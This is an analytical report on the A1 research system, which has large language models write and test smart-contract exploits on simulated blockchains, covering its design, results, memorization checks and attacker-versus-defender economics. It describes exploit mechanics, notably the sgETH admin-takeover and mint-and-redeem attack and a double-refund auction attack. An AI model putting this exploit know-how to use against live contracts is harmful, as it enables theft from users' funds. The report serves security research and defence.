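# The A1 agent and the claim that AI smart-contract exploitation favors attackers

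## Smart contracts and how A1 builds and tests an exploit

A1 is a software system that lets a large language model attack programs on a blockchain in simulation. The model writes an attack, runs it on a private copy of the chain, sees a record of what happened and tries again, until an attempt makes money or the permitted attempts run out. Arthur Gervais and Liyi Zhou (2025) presented A1 in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*. They reported that, when tested on 36 historical attacks from 2021 to 2025, A1 produced its own working attack in 26 cases. They also claimed that if attackers and defenders both had such a tool, attackers would cover their costs on thefts worth $6,000, while outsiders who look for flaws to collect a reward would need flaws worth $60,000.

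The economic claim uses the cost per scan from the tests behind the capability claim, and it assumes that the tool works. It therefore depends heavily on what A1 does in a test and what its makers count as a success.

Gervais is a professor of information security at University College London, and Zhou lectures in computer science at the University of Sydney. On the paper, both also list a company, Decentralized Intelligence AG, and a research centre at Berkeley. The paper has four versions, dated July 2025 to January 2026, which differ in places. The paper tests A1 only on old cases. In The Register's *At last, a use case for AI agents with sky-high ROI* (2025), a reporter asked whether A1 had found any zero-days (flaws not yet known to anyone who could fix them), and Zhou answered, "No zero-days for this paper (yet)."

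### Programs that hold money

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies. A smart contract is a program on that ledger that holds and moves funds by fixed rules. Anyone can call its public functions by sending a transaction, and no person reviews the call before the contract pays out. Ethereum is the best-known blockchain that runs smart contracts. Binance Smart Chain, or BSC, runs contracts in the same format because both chains use the Ethereum Virtual Machine, an execution environment in which the same code and inputs always give the same result. Decentralized finance, or DeFi, consists of trading, lending and similar services run by smart contracts. These contracts can call one another, and many flaws arise from combinations that developers did not anticipate.

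Smart contracts routinely secure more than $100 billion in assets, according to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026). Gervais and Zhou put the losses so far at more than $11.59 billion. Anthropic cites a single theft of over $120 million from the trading protocol Balancer in November 2025.

An exploit is a sequence of transactions that uses a flaw in a contract to take funds from it. In most software, nobody can say how much a flaw is worth, because that depends on what an attacker can reach through it. A smart contract holds the money itself, its balance is public, and its source code often is too. A researcher can copy the chain as it stood at some past moment, run an exploit on the copy, and see how much the attacker's balance grows. This copy is called a forked chain, and nothing that happens on it affects the real one. For the same reason, Anthropic's benchmark of 405 exploited contracts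 measures a flaw's value by the assets on the chain rather than by bounties or guesswork.

Project teams, who run the contracts and whose users bear the loss if one is robbed, have had roughly three kinds of help. They hire auditors, specialists who read the code and report flaws. Gervais and Zhou describe this work as thorough but slow and uneven in quality. A reported flaw is more convincing with a runnable attack, and *PoCo* (2025) presents a language-model system that produces one from the auditor's report. Teams can also run a fuzzer, a tool that searches for flaws by executing a program on many generated inputs. Fuzzers can run continuously and don't require an understanding of the contract, but they usually choose from a fixed set of actions, so they can miss an attack that requires building something new. One fuzzer, VERITE, came with a published set of past attacks, and Gervais and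 Zhou used 27 of these and nine others to make up their 36. Finally, many teams offer bug bounties, payments to outsiders who report a flaw instead of using it. According to Zhou, these rewards are often capped at 10 percent.

Language models can also read code quickly, but a model that is only asked for bugs tends to report some whether or not any exist. The Register noted that these false reports had become so numerous that open-source projects like curl, a data-transfer tool, banned AI-generated vulnerability reports. Gervais and Zhou write that, with smart contracts, models overgeneralize from familiar patterns, mishandle the long hexadecimal addresses that identify contracts, and reason poorly about whether an attack would be profitable. Above all, a model that only reads code cannot check whether a suspected bug is real, and A1 is an attempt to give it a way to do so.

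### Six tools and five turns

A1 starts with a blockchain, one or more contract addresses and a block number. Its tools all work on the chain as it stood at that block, which for a historical incident means before the theft.

A source fetcher obtains the contract's code. Many contracts are proxies, meaning that the address users call holds only a stub, which forwards each call to another contract that the project team can replace. The fetcher uses the stub's bytecode and storage to identify which contract received those calls at the chosen block. A constructor-parameter reader goes back to the transaction that created the contract and recovers its initial settings, such as token addresses, fees and access rights, which the source code alone may not show. A state reader calls the contract's read-only public functions to record its state at that block. A code sanitizer removes comments, unused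 code and surplus library files, which gives the model less to read and removes documentation that might mislead it.

The model uses this material to write an exploit, which is itself a small contract in Solidity, the usual language for Ethereum programs. The prompt gives the model the role of a security analyst whose job is to produce a profitable exploit of a serious flaw. The model can reason freely but must put its code inside a marked block. A simple parser extracts the code and passes it to the execution tool, which compiles the exploit and runs it on a forked chain with Forge, a testing program for Solidity.

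Stolen tokens are of little use to a thief until somebody buys them, so Gervais and Zhou also gave the model a ready-made trading library, DexUtils. It searches Uniswap, PancakeSwap and similar exchanges for the route with the most money available on the other side. If a token has no good direct market, the library tries going through an intermediate token M, and rates that route by the thinner of its two legs:

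L(base → M → target) = min{ L(base, M), L(M, target) }

The model can thus spend its effort on the flaw and leave the selling to code that already works.

After each execution, the model receives a yes-or-no result for whether the exploit made a profit, a trace of the calls and the changes they caused, and, if the contract cancelled the transaction, the reason. It then writes a new version. The next prompt includes the earlier exploits but focuses on feedback from the latest one. This saves money, but the model may no longer see details of an early trace by the third or fourth turn. A run ends when an exploit succeeds or the model has used five turns.

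The design could host several agents at once, each looking for a different class of flaw, but the tests used only one. A1 checks an exploit by running it on the forked chain, rather than having a second model grade the first model's argument. This is the main difference between A1 and a model that writes bug reports.

### What counts as profit

The sixth tool, the revenue normalizer, checks whether an exploit has earned anything. On Ethereum, each exploit starts with 100,000 ETH (the chain's own currency), 100,000 of a tokenized form of ETH, and ten million each of the dollar-pegged tokens USDC and USDT. On BSC, it starts with matching amounts of BNB (that chain's currency) and two dollar-pegged tokens. These reserves stand in for flash loans, which let anyone borrow large sums without collateral if they repay within the same transaction. Real attackers often use flash loans, but the reserves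 mean the model does not have to write code to borrow common tokens.

Because an exploit starts with large token balances, it could sell a million of its own USDC for ETH and appear to profit without stealing anything. To prevent this, the normalizer adjusts the balances after the attack. It sells any tokens the exploit has more of than it started with for ETH or BNB, and uses ETH or BNB to buy back any it has less of. In this example, the exploit must buy back its million USDC, and the trading fees leave it with a small loss.

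In symbols, let B_i(t) be the balance of token t before the attack and B_f(t) the balance after settlement. The test requires

B_f(t) ≥ B_i(t) for every token t,

and the profit is

Π = B_f(base) − B_i(base),

where "base" is the chain's own currency. An exploit therefore cannot gain by running down one pile to raise another, and it gets no credit for tokens that nobody will buy.

This is a strict test of whether a flaw yields money, but it can overstate what a thief would have kept. The 100,000 ETH is worth about $165 million, calculated here from the exchange rate implied by the paper's figures for the sgETH attack described below. A real attacker would have to find the capital that an exploit needs and perhaps pay a fee for it. On a live chain, other traders may also spot a profitable transaction and get theirs in first, which can't happen on a forked chain.

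The model is not told to extract as much money as possible, and Gervais and Zhou point out that the funds at risk may exceed what A1 took. They also count as successes five exploits that earned almost nothing, because they inspected them by hand and found them related to the real flaw. Those five successes rest more on that inspection than on the profit test.

### The sgETH attack in three turns

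The sgETH token provides a real example of the loop. sgETH is an Ethereum token that represents ETH held in a shared deposit contract, here called "the vault", and its holders can return it to the vault for ETH. In September 2023, the function that transfers ownership of the token contract did not check who was calling it, so anyone could appoint a new administrator. An administrator can grant the right to mint (create) tokens, and a minter can create sgETH with no ETH behind it.

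In the first turn, A1's exploit fails because the contract refuses a call for lack of permission. The model receives this reason as feedback, which shows that the exploit must have the right role before trying to use it. In the second turn, the exploit tries to sell sgETH on an exchange, but there is no market for it. A bug report might well have ended here, with the flaw described correctly but no way to profit from it. In the third turn, the model instead redeems the tokens through the protocol itself, which pays out 2.36 ETH, about $3,885 at the time.

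The January 2026 version of the paper prints the finished exploit, which includes precautions that this summary omits. The exploit creates a helper contract and makes it the new administrator, so that the attacker retains the role during the transfer. The helper grants minting rights to the main exploit contract and to the vault. The exploit then subtracts the part set aside for fees from the vault's ETH balance, compares the result with the vault's own count of outstanding shares, and takes the smaller figure. It reduces that figure by the currency's smallest unit, mints that amount of sgETH and withdraws. This calculation keeps the exploit from requesting more than the vault will pay, which would cancel the whole transaction.

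Gervais and Zhou use the case to argue that A1 finds exploits that fuzzers miss. The attack needs two cooperating addresses, and a fuzzer that tried several addresses on every contract would have to test a rapidly growing number of combinations. They make a similar point with GAME, an auction contract that refunded the previous highest bidder before it updated its own records. A1's exploit bids 80 percent of the money in the contract and then outbids itself by the minimum. When the refund arrives, the exploit's receiving function bids again while the records still list the large bid as the one to refund, so the contract refunds it twice. To find this exploit, a tool has to write a contract with its own behaviour, which fuzzers don't normally do.

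The input for sgETH gave A1 some help, though, because it included the addresses of both the token contract and the vault that held the ETH. A scanner checking newly created contracts would have to discover that the two belong together.

### Where the design stops

A1 handles only contracts that run on the Ethereum Virtual Machine and have public source code. It excludes thefts that begin with a stolen key or a corrupt administrator because Gervais and Zhou wanted flaws that anyone could exploit without special access and that a simulation could confirm. They also assume unrestricted access to the models, with no content policy that might block a request to write an attack. That assumption is less safe outside research, for anyone planning to run such a system on a commercial provider's model.

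A1 is weak at attacks that need a numerical search. The RFB token drew its "random" numbers from properties of the current block, which an attacker can predict. A1 recognized the flaw from the execution trace, but it had no general programming tool to search for a favourable moment, which a human analyst would do with a short Python script. One run in twelve still produced a profitable exploit. Gervais and Zhou propose adding such a search tool, which looks like modest engineering work, so this limit probably reflects the 2025 prototype more than the approach.

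A1 runs each exploit from a single entry point against a chain frozen at one block. This works well for a theft that completes in one transaction, but poorly for one in which the attacker deposits funds, waits for a price or a vote to change, and then returns in a later transaction.

A contract author who expected AI models to read the code could also choose function and variable names that mislead them. The sanitizer removes comments but leaves these names in place. The profit test would stop a resulting false alarm from counting as an exploit, but the model would have wasted some of the five turns it gets per run and might miss a real flaw as a result.

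### The decision to keep the code back

The draft of 8 July 2025 indicated that A1 would be open source, but the researchers dropped that plan within days. Zhou told The Register that they were "not yet sure whether it's the right move, given how powerful A1 is", and referred to concerns raised earlier in the interview, chiefly that a thief can take everything in a contract while an honest finder gets a small share. Zhou also advised project teams to monitor their own contracts continuously with tools like A1, though without its code they would have to build or buy one.

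No full release seems to have followed. In November 2025, *SmartPoC* (2025) listed A1 among three exploit generators with no publicly runnable implementation. In April 2026, *V2E* (2026) mentioned only a demo version. To compare its own system with A1, *V2E* rebuilt A1 from the demo's framework and the procedure and core prompts in the A1 paper. With the same six models, two runs per model and five turns per run, the rebuilt system solved 22 of the 36 incidents, while the original solved 26.

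That result suggests the withdrawal gave little protection. Most of A1's ability comes from commercial and open models that anyone can rent or download, and the paper describes the rest closely enough for a competent team to reproduce most of its performance. The result is also the closest thing to an outside replication of the capability claim, though the four missing incidents suggest how much the exact count depends on details of the build and on luck between runs.

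## What the experiments measured

Gervais and Zhou tested A1 on 36 thefts that took place on Ethereum and BSC between April 2021 and April 2025. Of these, 27 came from the VERITE benchmark. According to the January 2026 version of the paper, they ran each of six language models twice on every incident, for a total of 432 runs between 27 June and 2 July 2025.

The experiments used OpenAI's o3-pro and o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 MoE. All were current in mid-2025, so the success rates reflect models from that time.

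Every target had a flaw that someone had already used to steal money, and the prompt suggested kinds of flaws to look for, such as missing access controls and tokens whose balances shrink by design. The tests therefore measure how often A1 can exploit an existing flaw. They provide little evidence about how much work it takes to find one flawed contract among thousands of sound ones.

### Success rates and their denominators

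Between them, the models solved 26 of the 36 incidents. The best-known success rate, 88.5 percent for o3-pro, is the 23 incidents it solved divided by those 26, so it excludes the ten that no model solved. The Register repeated the figure as o3-pro's success rate without mentioning this. With two runs at each incident, o3-pro solved 64 percent of all 36. A single run succeeded 54 percent of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 43 to 65 percent.

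| Model | Average cost per run | Incidents solved | Share of the 26 | Share of all 36 | Share of single runs | Cost per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | $3.59 | 23 | 88.5% | 64% | 54% | $6.63 |
| o3 | $0.35 | 19 | 73.1% | 53% | 43% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.56 | 12 | 46.2% | 33% | 25% | $2.24 |
| R1 | $0.10 | 10 | 38.5% | 28% | 17% | $0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.03 | 8 | 30.8% | 22% | 15% | $0.20 |
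| Qwen3 MoE | $0.03 | 8 | 30.8% | 22% | 18% | $0.17 |

The shares of all 36 and the costs per successful run are calculated from the paper's run counts and average costs. The cheap models look efficient in the last column mostly because they solved the easier incidents. The more useful comparison is between the two OpenAI models, where o3 solved 19 incidents at a tenth of the price of o3-pro, which solved 23.

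The experiment cost $335.38 in model fees, more than three quarters of it for o3-pro. Some of the paper's other totals are wrong. Gervais and Zhou report an overall success rate of 16.8 percent, but their run counts add up to 124 successes in 432 runs, or 28.7 percent, so the reported rate is too low. They also report that an o3-pro run used an average of 74 million tokens (the word fragments providers bill for), but their turn-by-turn table shows thousands. At o3-pro's lowest rate of $20 per million, 74 million tokens would cost almost $1,500. The dollar figures are based on the smaller counts, so this error doesn't affect them.

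In its list of limitations, the paper estimates that covering the more than 10,000 known DeFi attacks would cost $4.8 million in model fees. That is hard to reconcile with the experiment's cost of about $9.32 per incident, which would come to about $93,000 for 10,000 incidents.

Four of the 26 solved incidents were each solved in only one of twelve runs, so repeating the experiment could easily produce a different total by chance.

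A1 relies on the idea that execution feedback helps a model correct itself, and o3-pro's results give this some support. It succeeded on the first turn in 10 of 72 runs and on the second turn in 17 of the 62 runs that continued. Its success rate per turn rose from 14 to 27 percent, even though the easiest cases had already dropped out. Fresh attempts without feedback should have done no better than the first ones. o3's rate stayed at about 13 percent. Later turns helped less. Averaged over the six models, turns two to five added 9.7, 3.7, 5.1 and 2.8 percentage points to the overall success rate. A cleaner test would compare five turns with feedback to five fresh attempts without it.

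### The comparison with fuzzers

A1 solved 17 of the 27 VERITE incidents, or 63 percent. This again counts an incident as solved if any of A1's twelve runs worked, but o3-pro by itself solved 15. A1 also solved all nine incidents that Gervais and Zhou added, so its overall result of 26 out of 36 depends partly on which nine they picked.

The VERITE fuzzer has a perfect score on the 27 projects only because they were chosen from its successes. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Contract Fuzzing Towards Profitable Vulnerabilities*, ran VERITE and an older fuzzer, ItyFuzz, on 61 projects that attackers had robbed. They ran each fuzzer five times per project, for up to 12 hours each time. VERITE produced a profitable exploit for 29 projects and ItyFuzz for ten. Their results table lists only the projects where a fuzzer succeeded, and VERITE succeeded on all of them. Gervais and Zhou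 drew their 27 from this table and acknowledge that it contains only successes.

This selection probably hurts A1 in the comparison. VERITE failed on 32 of the 61 projects, and Kong and colleagues attribute 17 of those failures to hard constraints, such as a contract that accepts only one particular number or address. A fuzzer rarely hits such a value by chance, but a language model can often read it in the code. In six more cases, one call needed a value returned by an earlier call, and a language model seems well suited to that problem too. A1 did not run on these 32 projects, so the two papers don't show whether it would beat VERITE on them.

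The comparison with ItyFuzz doesn't have this problem, since all ten of ItyFuzz's successes are among the 27. A1 solved seven of those ten, plus ten that ItyFuzz missed.

The ten incidents A1 failed to solve all come from VERITE, and seven of them are what Gervais and Zhou call tokenomics or pool accounting attacks. These attacks exploit tokens with unusual transfer rules, such as a fee or a burn on every transfer. The attacker sends tokens to an exchange's trading pool so that the pool's records no longer match its holdings. The attacker then withdraws the apparent surplus, often in a loop, and trades at the distorted price. By the paper's labels, A1 solved 6 of the 13 incidents of this kind and 20 of the 23 others.

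The likely reasons are in the failure logs. In the attack on the UPSWING token, the thief looped transfers and withdrawals, then sent a transfer of zero tokens to trigger a delayed update. A1's runs either collected trivial surpluses or missed the loop and the trigger. Other attacks needed a large, specific amount that appears nowhere in the code. When an attempt failed, the pool often returned only a generic error for breaking its pricing rule, and the models tried more variations on the same trade. VERITE handles this kind of problem better because its numerical optimizer adjusts the amounts step by step toward higher profit. Gervais and Zhou suggest combining the two methods, and A1's failures are good evidence for doing so.

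The other three failures had more varied causes. For the SUT token, the models searched for a market on an older version of an exchange when the attack needed a newer one. The HPAY attack required waiting between steps, which A1's test setup does not naturally allow. For MBC, the models often got the order or the amounts wrong.

### One theft supplies most of the money

Across the 26 solved incidents, A1's best exploits took $9.33 million in simulation. Of that, $8.59 million, or 92 percent, came from Uranium, an exchange robbed in April 2021. The other 25 incidents yielded about $736,000, including $299,000 from ShadowFi. The median for all 26, including five successes that yielded almost nothing, was roughly $6,300, calculated from the paper's table.

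These sums are a poor guide to how much money was at risk. The real thieves took $40.8 million from Uranium and $8.57 million from SafeMoon, where A1 took about $10,000. VERITE took about the same amount from SafeMoon, although it was built to maximize profit. A1 was not built for that, and its prompt asked for a conceptually simple strategy.

Gervais and Zhou state that A1 achieved the highest revenue on six VERITE incidents, but they name five, and their table supports five. On four of those, A1's lead over the next best result is under 2 percent, which differences in exchange rates could easily produce. The lead is substantial only on Bamboo, where A1 took $57,554 and the real attacker took $50,210.

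### Had the models seen the answers?

The attacks were public before the tests. Most have a working reproduction in DeFiHackLabs, an online collection of past exploits, so a model may have read the solution during training. Gervais and Zhou checked for this by masking eight older contracts that a model had exploited on its first turn. They deleted all the functions and gave the models the same request again. Little besides the name and address still identified each contract. Each model had two tries, and the stronger answer counted.

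Uranium was the clearest case of recall. Its trading pools were supposed to check, after each trade, that the product of their two balances had not fallen. The developers had changed a scaling factor from 1,000 to 10,000 in some places but not others, which made the check 100 times too lax, so a trader could take most of a pool for almost nothing. With the functions removed, o3-pro still described the mismatched factors, the hundredfold error and a plan of attack. Gervais and Zhou call this unambiguous evidence that the model's training data included the incident. Two other models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also confidently identified the flaw, while R1 described a nonexistent flaw in a function for migrating funds.

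The incident that accounts for 92 percent of the money also has the strongest evidence of memorization. Recall alone was not enough to produce an exploit, since Gemini 2.5 Pro named the flaw in the masked contract but failed to exploit the real one in both of its runs. Still, the possible memorization makes the $8.59 million a poor guide to what A1 would earn from a contract nobody has written about.

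The results for the other seven contracts are less worrying. Three models recognized the flaw in Uerii, a token that let anyone mint new coins, and R1 recognized a similar one in Melo. For four contracts, no model made even an educated guess. Gervais and Zhou conclude that memorization was limited to a few cases. That may be right, but the test can't establish it, because a model might fail to recall a flaw from a bare name and still recognize it in the code. The test also leaves out every incident that took more than one turn to solve.

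Better evidence comes from the five incidents that happened after June 2024, the training cutoff of o3 and o3-pro. o3-pro solved four of them and o3 solved three. In single runs, o3-pro succeeded 6 times out of 10 on the later incidents and 33 times out of 62 on the earlier ones, so its success rate did not fall on incidents it could not have memorized. The comparison is rough because all five later incidents are among the nine that Gervais and Zhou added, while the hardest cases are all in VERITE.

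The most recent incident, Aventa in April 2025, is a good test for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and R1. It happened three months after the cutoff that the paper lists for them, and DeFiHackLabs has no entry for it. All three models solved it, while both OpenAI models failed.

Using incidents from after a model's training cutoff does not fully prevent contamination. *CyberChainBench* (2026), a later benchmark of 541 incidents, also separates out attacks that postdate each model's training, but acknowledges that overlapping write-ups can still contaminate the results indirectly. Even so, these five incidents are the A1 paper's strongest evidence that the agent can work out an attack it has not seen. They yielded about $120,000 in total, or 1.3 percent of the $9.33 million. Anthropic later adopted the stricter practice of counting revenue only from contracts that attackers exploited after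 a model's cutoff.

None of the 36 was a new discovery. The Register wrote that A1 had "spotted nine additional vulnerable contracts", but these were the nine historical incidents that Gervais and Zhou had added to the test set.

### Finishing before the thief

An exploit is useful to an attacker or a defender only if they have it before someone else empties the contract. Gervais and Zhou therefore measured attack windows, the time between a flaw appearing on the chain and its historical exploitation. They replayed each working exploit at earlier blocks, halving the search range each time, to find the first block where it worked. This gave a usable window for 19 incidents. The other exploits depended too much on outside conditions to replay reliably.

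The researchers then simulated a race. For each model and each of seven delays, from zero to seven days, they drew 100,000 random pairs, each made up of one A1 running time and one attack window. A1 won if it finished in the time left in the window after the delay. Runs averaged 34 minutes with o3-pro and about 6 minutes with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

In the abstract, Gervais and Zhou report that immediate detection gives a success probability of 86–89 percent, which drops to 6–21 percent after a week's delay. These are two different quantities. The 86–89 percent is the chance that A1 finishes in time, whether or not it finds anything. The 6–21 percent also requires a working exploit. If τ is the running time, W the attack window, d the delay and S the share of runs that succeed, the second quantity is

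S × P(τ ≤ W − d).

For o3-pro with no delay, this is 0.542 × 0.859, or 46.5 percent, which is the figure in the paper's own table of delays. The same multiplication reproduces the zero-delay figure for every other model. Dividing the table's values by S gives the chance of finishing in time at each delay:

| Delay | None | 1 hour | 6 hours | 12 hours | 1 day | 3 days | 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
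| o3-pro finishes in time | 86% | 84% | 70% | 55% | 50% | 44% | 39% |
| o3-pro finishes in time with a working exploit | 46.5% | 45.3% | 38.1% | 30.0% | 27.0% | 24.0% | 21.0% |

In a like-for-like comparison, a week's delay cuts o3-pro's chance of success from 46.5 to 21.0 percent, a drop of a little over half. The abstract implies a drop of three quarters or more. The proportional drop is about the same for all six models because the differences in their speed are small compared with windows of hours or days.

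Gervais and Zhou write that half of the windows lasted longer than 24 days, but the table also shows that this is wrong. If half had lasted that long, A1 would finish in time in at least half of the simulated races even after a delay of seven days, but it does so in only 39 percent. The share reaches 50 percent at a delay of one day, so they probably meant 24 hours. The correction matters to project teams because it means that about half of these thieves struck within a day of the flaw becoming exploitable.

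The simulation's stated precision is also misleading. Gervais and Zhou give margins of about 0.2 percentage points, which is correct for the random error from 100,000 draws. But the draws all come from the same 19 windows, or 18, the number their percentages are based on. The 39 percent at seven days is 7 windows out of 18, and an ordinary 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 20 to 61 percent.

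The sample also contains only flaws that a thief eventually exploited. A flaw that an auditor caught, or that nobody has noticed yet, has no attack window in this sense. As far as anyone knows, these thieves were not competing with tools like A1. If many people scanned each new contract within minutes, the windows would be shorter than the historical ones.

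## The break-even argument and what it assumes

Gervais and Zhou also consider what happens when everyone can run a tool like A1. An attacker and a bounty hunter, whom they call "the defender", race to analyse each new contract. Both use the same software at the same price and differ only in what they earn from a flaw. The Register misread the result when it described a gap between attackers with AI tools and defenders with traditional ones.

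### Two thresholds

Let c be the cost of one scan, ρ the share of scanned contracts that contain an exploitable flaw, V the money an attacker can take through one flaw, and b the fraction of V that a bounty pays. Each side wins half the races. On average, one scan earns

attacker: ρV/2 − c

bounty hunter: ρbV/2 − c

Each side breaks even where its expression equals zero:

attacker: V = 2c/ρ

bounty hunter: V = 2c/(bρ)

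The paper sets c at $3, ρ at 0.1% and b at 10%, which gives break-even values of $6,000 for the attacker and $60,000 for the bounty hunter. Suppose every flaw is worth $6,000. A thousand scans cost $3,000 and turn up one flaw. The attacker gets to it first half the time and so earns $3,000 on average, which equals the cost of the scans. A bounty hunter who got to the same flaw first would collect only $600.

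The same gap appears in how common flaws must be for each side to break even. If each flaw is worth $60,000, the attacker breaks even when one contract in 10,000 is flawed, while the bounty hunter needs one in 1,000.

Gervais and Zhou also argue that attackers' scanning capacity should grow faster because they have more to reinvest. A $100,000 theft pays for about 33,000 more scans, while the $10,000 bounty for the same flaw pays for about 3,300. But at that exploit value the bounty hunter also makes money, about $2 per scan against the attacker's $47 (calculated here from the formulas), and can keep scanning. The difference in reinvestment matters only if money limits scanning. At $3 each, 100,000 scans cost $300,000, which a security firm could raise. Scanners may well run out of new contracts worth scanning before they run out of money.

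### What changes the thresholds and what doesn't

The tenfold gap between the two thresholds is 1/b, which follows from the assumption that bounties pay 10 percent (b = 0.1). Scan cost and incidence rate enter both thresholds in the same way, so a cheaper or more skilful model changes both thresholds but not their ratio. None of A1's test results affects the ratio.

The dollar amounts do depend on the tests, and two of the inputs are doubtful. The paper describes $3 as the 95th percentile of o3-pro's cost per run, but the average was $3.59. Nearly half of the o3-pro runs reached a fifth turn, and five turns at average prices cost $5.16, so the true 95th percentile is probably above $5. The formulas also assume that a scan always finds a flaw if there is one, but o3-pro succeeded in 54% of runs. The table shows the effect of changing these inputs while keeping ρ at 0.1% and b at 10%. Every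 row after the first is this report's own calculation from the paper's figures.

| Inputs | Attacker breaks even at | Bounty hunter breaks even at |
|---|---|---|
| $3 per scan, no failures (the paper's case) | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| o3-pro's average cost of $3.59, no failures | $7,180 | $71,800 |
| o3-pro at $3.59, 54% success | $13,300 | $133,000 |
| o3-pro at $3.59 plus $3 overhead, 54% success | $24,300 | $243,000 |
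| o3 at $0.35, 43% success | $1,600 | $16,300 |
| o3 at $0.35 plus $3 overhead, 43% success | $15,600 | $156,000 |

The rows with failures assume that both sides fail on the same contracts. If they sometimes fail on different ones, each side finds some flaws that the other misses. If o3-pro's two runs on each incident represent the two sides, at least one run succeeded in 64 percent of cases, which lowers the figures in the third row to about $11,200 and $112,000.

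The $3 overhead comes from another formula in the paper, discussed below. The break-even formulas don't include overhead, and Gervais and Zhou acknowledge that they left out hardware, electricity and human triage (sorting real findings from useless ones). For a cheap model like o3, those costs could easily exceed the model fees.

The incidence rate is even less certain. Gervais and Zhou say they calibrated 0.1% from past DeFi incidents, but they also plot rates of 0.01% and 0.001%. At the lowest rate, the thresholds rise to $600,000 and $6 million. The formulas also treat ρ and V as independent, but contracts that hold a lot of money have usually been audited more, so the most profitable flaws are probably rarer.

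Falling costs should make smaller targets worth attacking. The security firm zkSecurity argues in *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* (2026) that this is already happening. It cites PeckShield, which tracks blockchain thefts and counted 16 hacks in January 2026 and a record 50 in August, while August's losses were about half of July's. This fits the prediction, although a count of hacks can't show how many of the thieves used AI.

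### The claim of profit after 30 days

The paper's other formula comes from a different scenario, in which only defenders have A1 and thieves rely on older methods. It puts a defender's average profit from scanning one contract at

ρ × R × S × P(τ ≤ W − d) − C

P × S is the chance, taken from the race simulation, that A1 finishes in time with a working exploit after a delay d. R is the average revenue from a successful exploit, with each exploit's revenue capped at $20,000 so that a few huge thefts don't dominate the average. C is the 95th percentile of run costs plus $3 for infrastructure.

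Gervais and Zhou claim that, at an incidence rate of 0.1%, o3-pro stays profitable even after a delay of 30 days, and Zhou repeated this to The Register. The paper's own numbers contradict it. After seven days, P × S for o3-pro is 21 percent. Because of the cap, R cannot exceed $20,000, so expected revenue is at most

0.001 × 0.21 × $20,000 = $4.20

per contract. An average run plus the overhead costs $6.59, and a longer delay can only reduce the revenue.

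Even that calculation is generous, because applying the cap to A1's best exploit for each of the 26 solved incidents gives an average of only about $9,100 (calculated here). At that average, o3-pro would bring in $4.24 per contract with no delay and still lose money. To break even, it would need an incidence rate of about 0.16% with no delay and 0.34% with a week's delay. The January 2026 version of the paper gives the rate for the 30-day claim as 0.1% in its text and 0.6% in the figure caption, and the formula's result is much closer to 0.6%. Without the cap, average revenue would be about $359,000 and the claim would hold at seven days, but nearly all of that revenue comes from Uranium.

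The formula also counts the full value of a simulated theft as income, even though only defenders have A1 in this scenario. A bounty hunter paid 10 percent of that amount would receive at most $0.93 per contract with no delay. At this incidence rate, the paper's conclusion that profitable defensive deployment "is already feasible" therefore can't apply to bounty hunters and could apply only to someone who keeps or protects the full amount.

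### What bounties actually pay

The 10 percent figure has a basis in Immunefi's *A DeFi Security Standard*, which proposed in 2021 that projects price bounties as a share of the damage a flaw could cause, and recommended 10 percent for most of them. Immunefi hosts bounty programs for many projects, and their terms often include minimums and caps that the break-even argument leaves out.

Immunefi's *Immutable* (2025), the bounty page of a blockchain gaming company, offers 10 percent of the funds directly affected by a critical flaw, with a minimum of $50,000 and a maximum of $1 million. Another program on Immunefi also offers 10 percent, but with a minimum of $10,000 and a maximum of $50,000. The table applies these terms to the paper's two thresholds and to Immunefi's figures for the median theft ($2.2 million) and average theft ($24.5 million) in 2024–2025.

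| Exploit value | Flat 10% | Immutable | Program with $50,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6,000 | $600 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| $60,000 | $6,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| $2.2 million | $220,000 | $220,000 | $50,000 |
| $24.5 million | $2.45 million | $1 million | $50,000 |

For small flaws, the minimum bounties reverse the gap. Reporting a $6,000 flaw to Immutable pays more than eight times as much as exploiting it. With the paper's cost and incidence rate, a bounty hunter breaks even on a $6,000 reward, so either program's minimum is enough however little money is at risk. For very large flaws, the caps on bounties widen the gap well beyond tenfold. An average-sized theft would pay 490 times the smaller program's maximum bounty.

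Reserve, a project that issues asset-backed currencies, limits its Immunefi rewards for critical flaws to 5 percent of the funds at risk but guarantees at least $100,000. It pays nothing for flaws that have already been reported. Both Reserve and Immutable require bounty hunters to prove their identity, which a thief doesn't have to do. If a contract has no bounty program, b is zero and a bounty hunter can't break even at any exploit value.

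### What a thief gets to keep

An attacker may not end up with all of V, because laundering costs money and a thief may go to prison. If the attacker keeps a fraction k, the threshold becomes 2c/(kρ) and the gap shrinks from 1/b to k/b. An attacker who keeps half would break even at $12,000, leaving a fivefold gap. The gap would close only if attackers kept no more of V than a bounty pays.

The Register considered the legal risk small, citing an estimated enforcement rate of 0.05 percent for cybercrime and the regulatory climate in the US at the time. At that rate, even a punishment that a thief would pay $10 million to avoid has an expected cost of $5,000, which is a small fraction of a $100,000 theft but most of a $6,000 one. The estimate covers cybercrime in general, so it may be a poor guide to thefts that leave a permanent public record.

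Rival attackers are a bigger problem for the argument. With n equally fast searchers, each wins one race in n, and the attacker's threshold rises from 2c/ρ to nc/ρ. If flaws are worth $100,000 and the incidence rate is 0.1%, each contract holds $100 of exploit value on average, enough to cover the costs of 33 attackers at $3 each. If more join, they all lose money on average. This undermines the idea that attackers would keep reinvesting large profits. But the competition doesn't help bounty hunters, who would start losing money once there were more than three searchers in total, or users, whose money is still stolen.

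### Contracts that nobody can patch

A report protects the money in a contract only if somebody can act on it, but the argument counts a report as a win for the defender. Some contracts cannot be upgraded or paused. For these, Immutable's terms count the combined damage from repeated attacks, up to the usual cap. This may increase the finder's reward, but it does not fix the flaw.

A white hat (a hacker who acts to protect the owners) could instead use the flaw to move the money to safety. The Security Alliance (SEAL) wrote a standard agreement, Safe Harbor, that projects use to authorize such rescues in advance. It did so after the Nomad theft, in which attackers drained more than $190 million over several hours while white hats held back because they lacked legal protection. Projects including Uniswap, PancakeSwap and Balancer have adopted the agreement.

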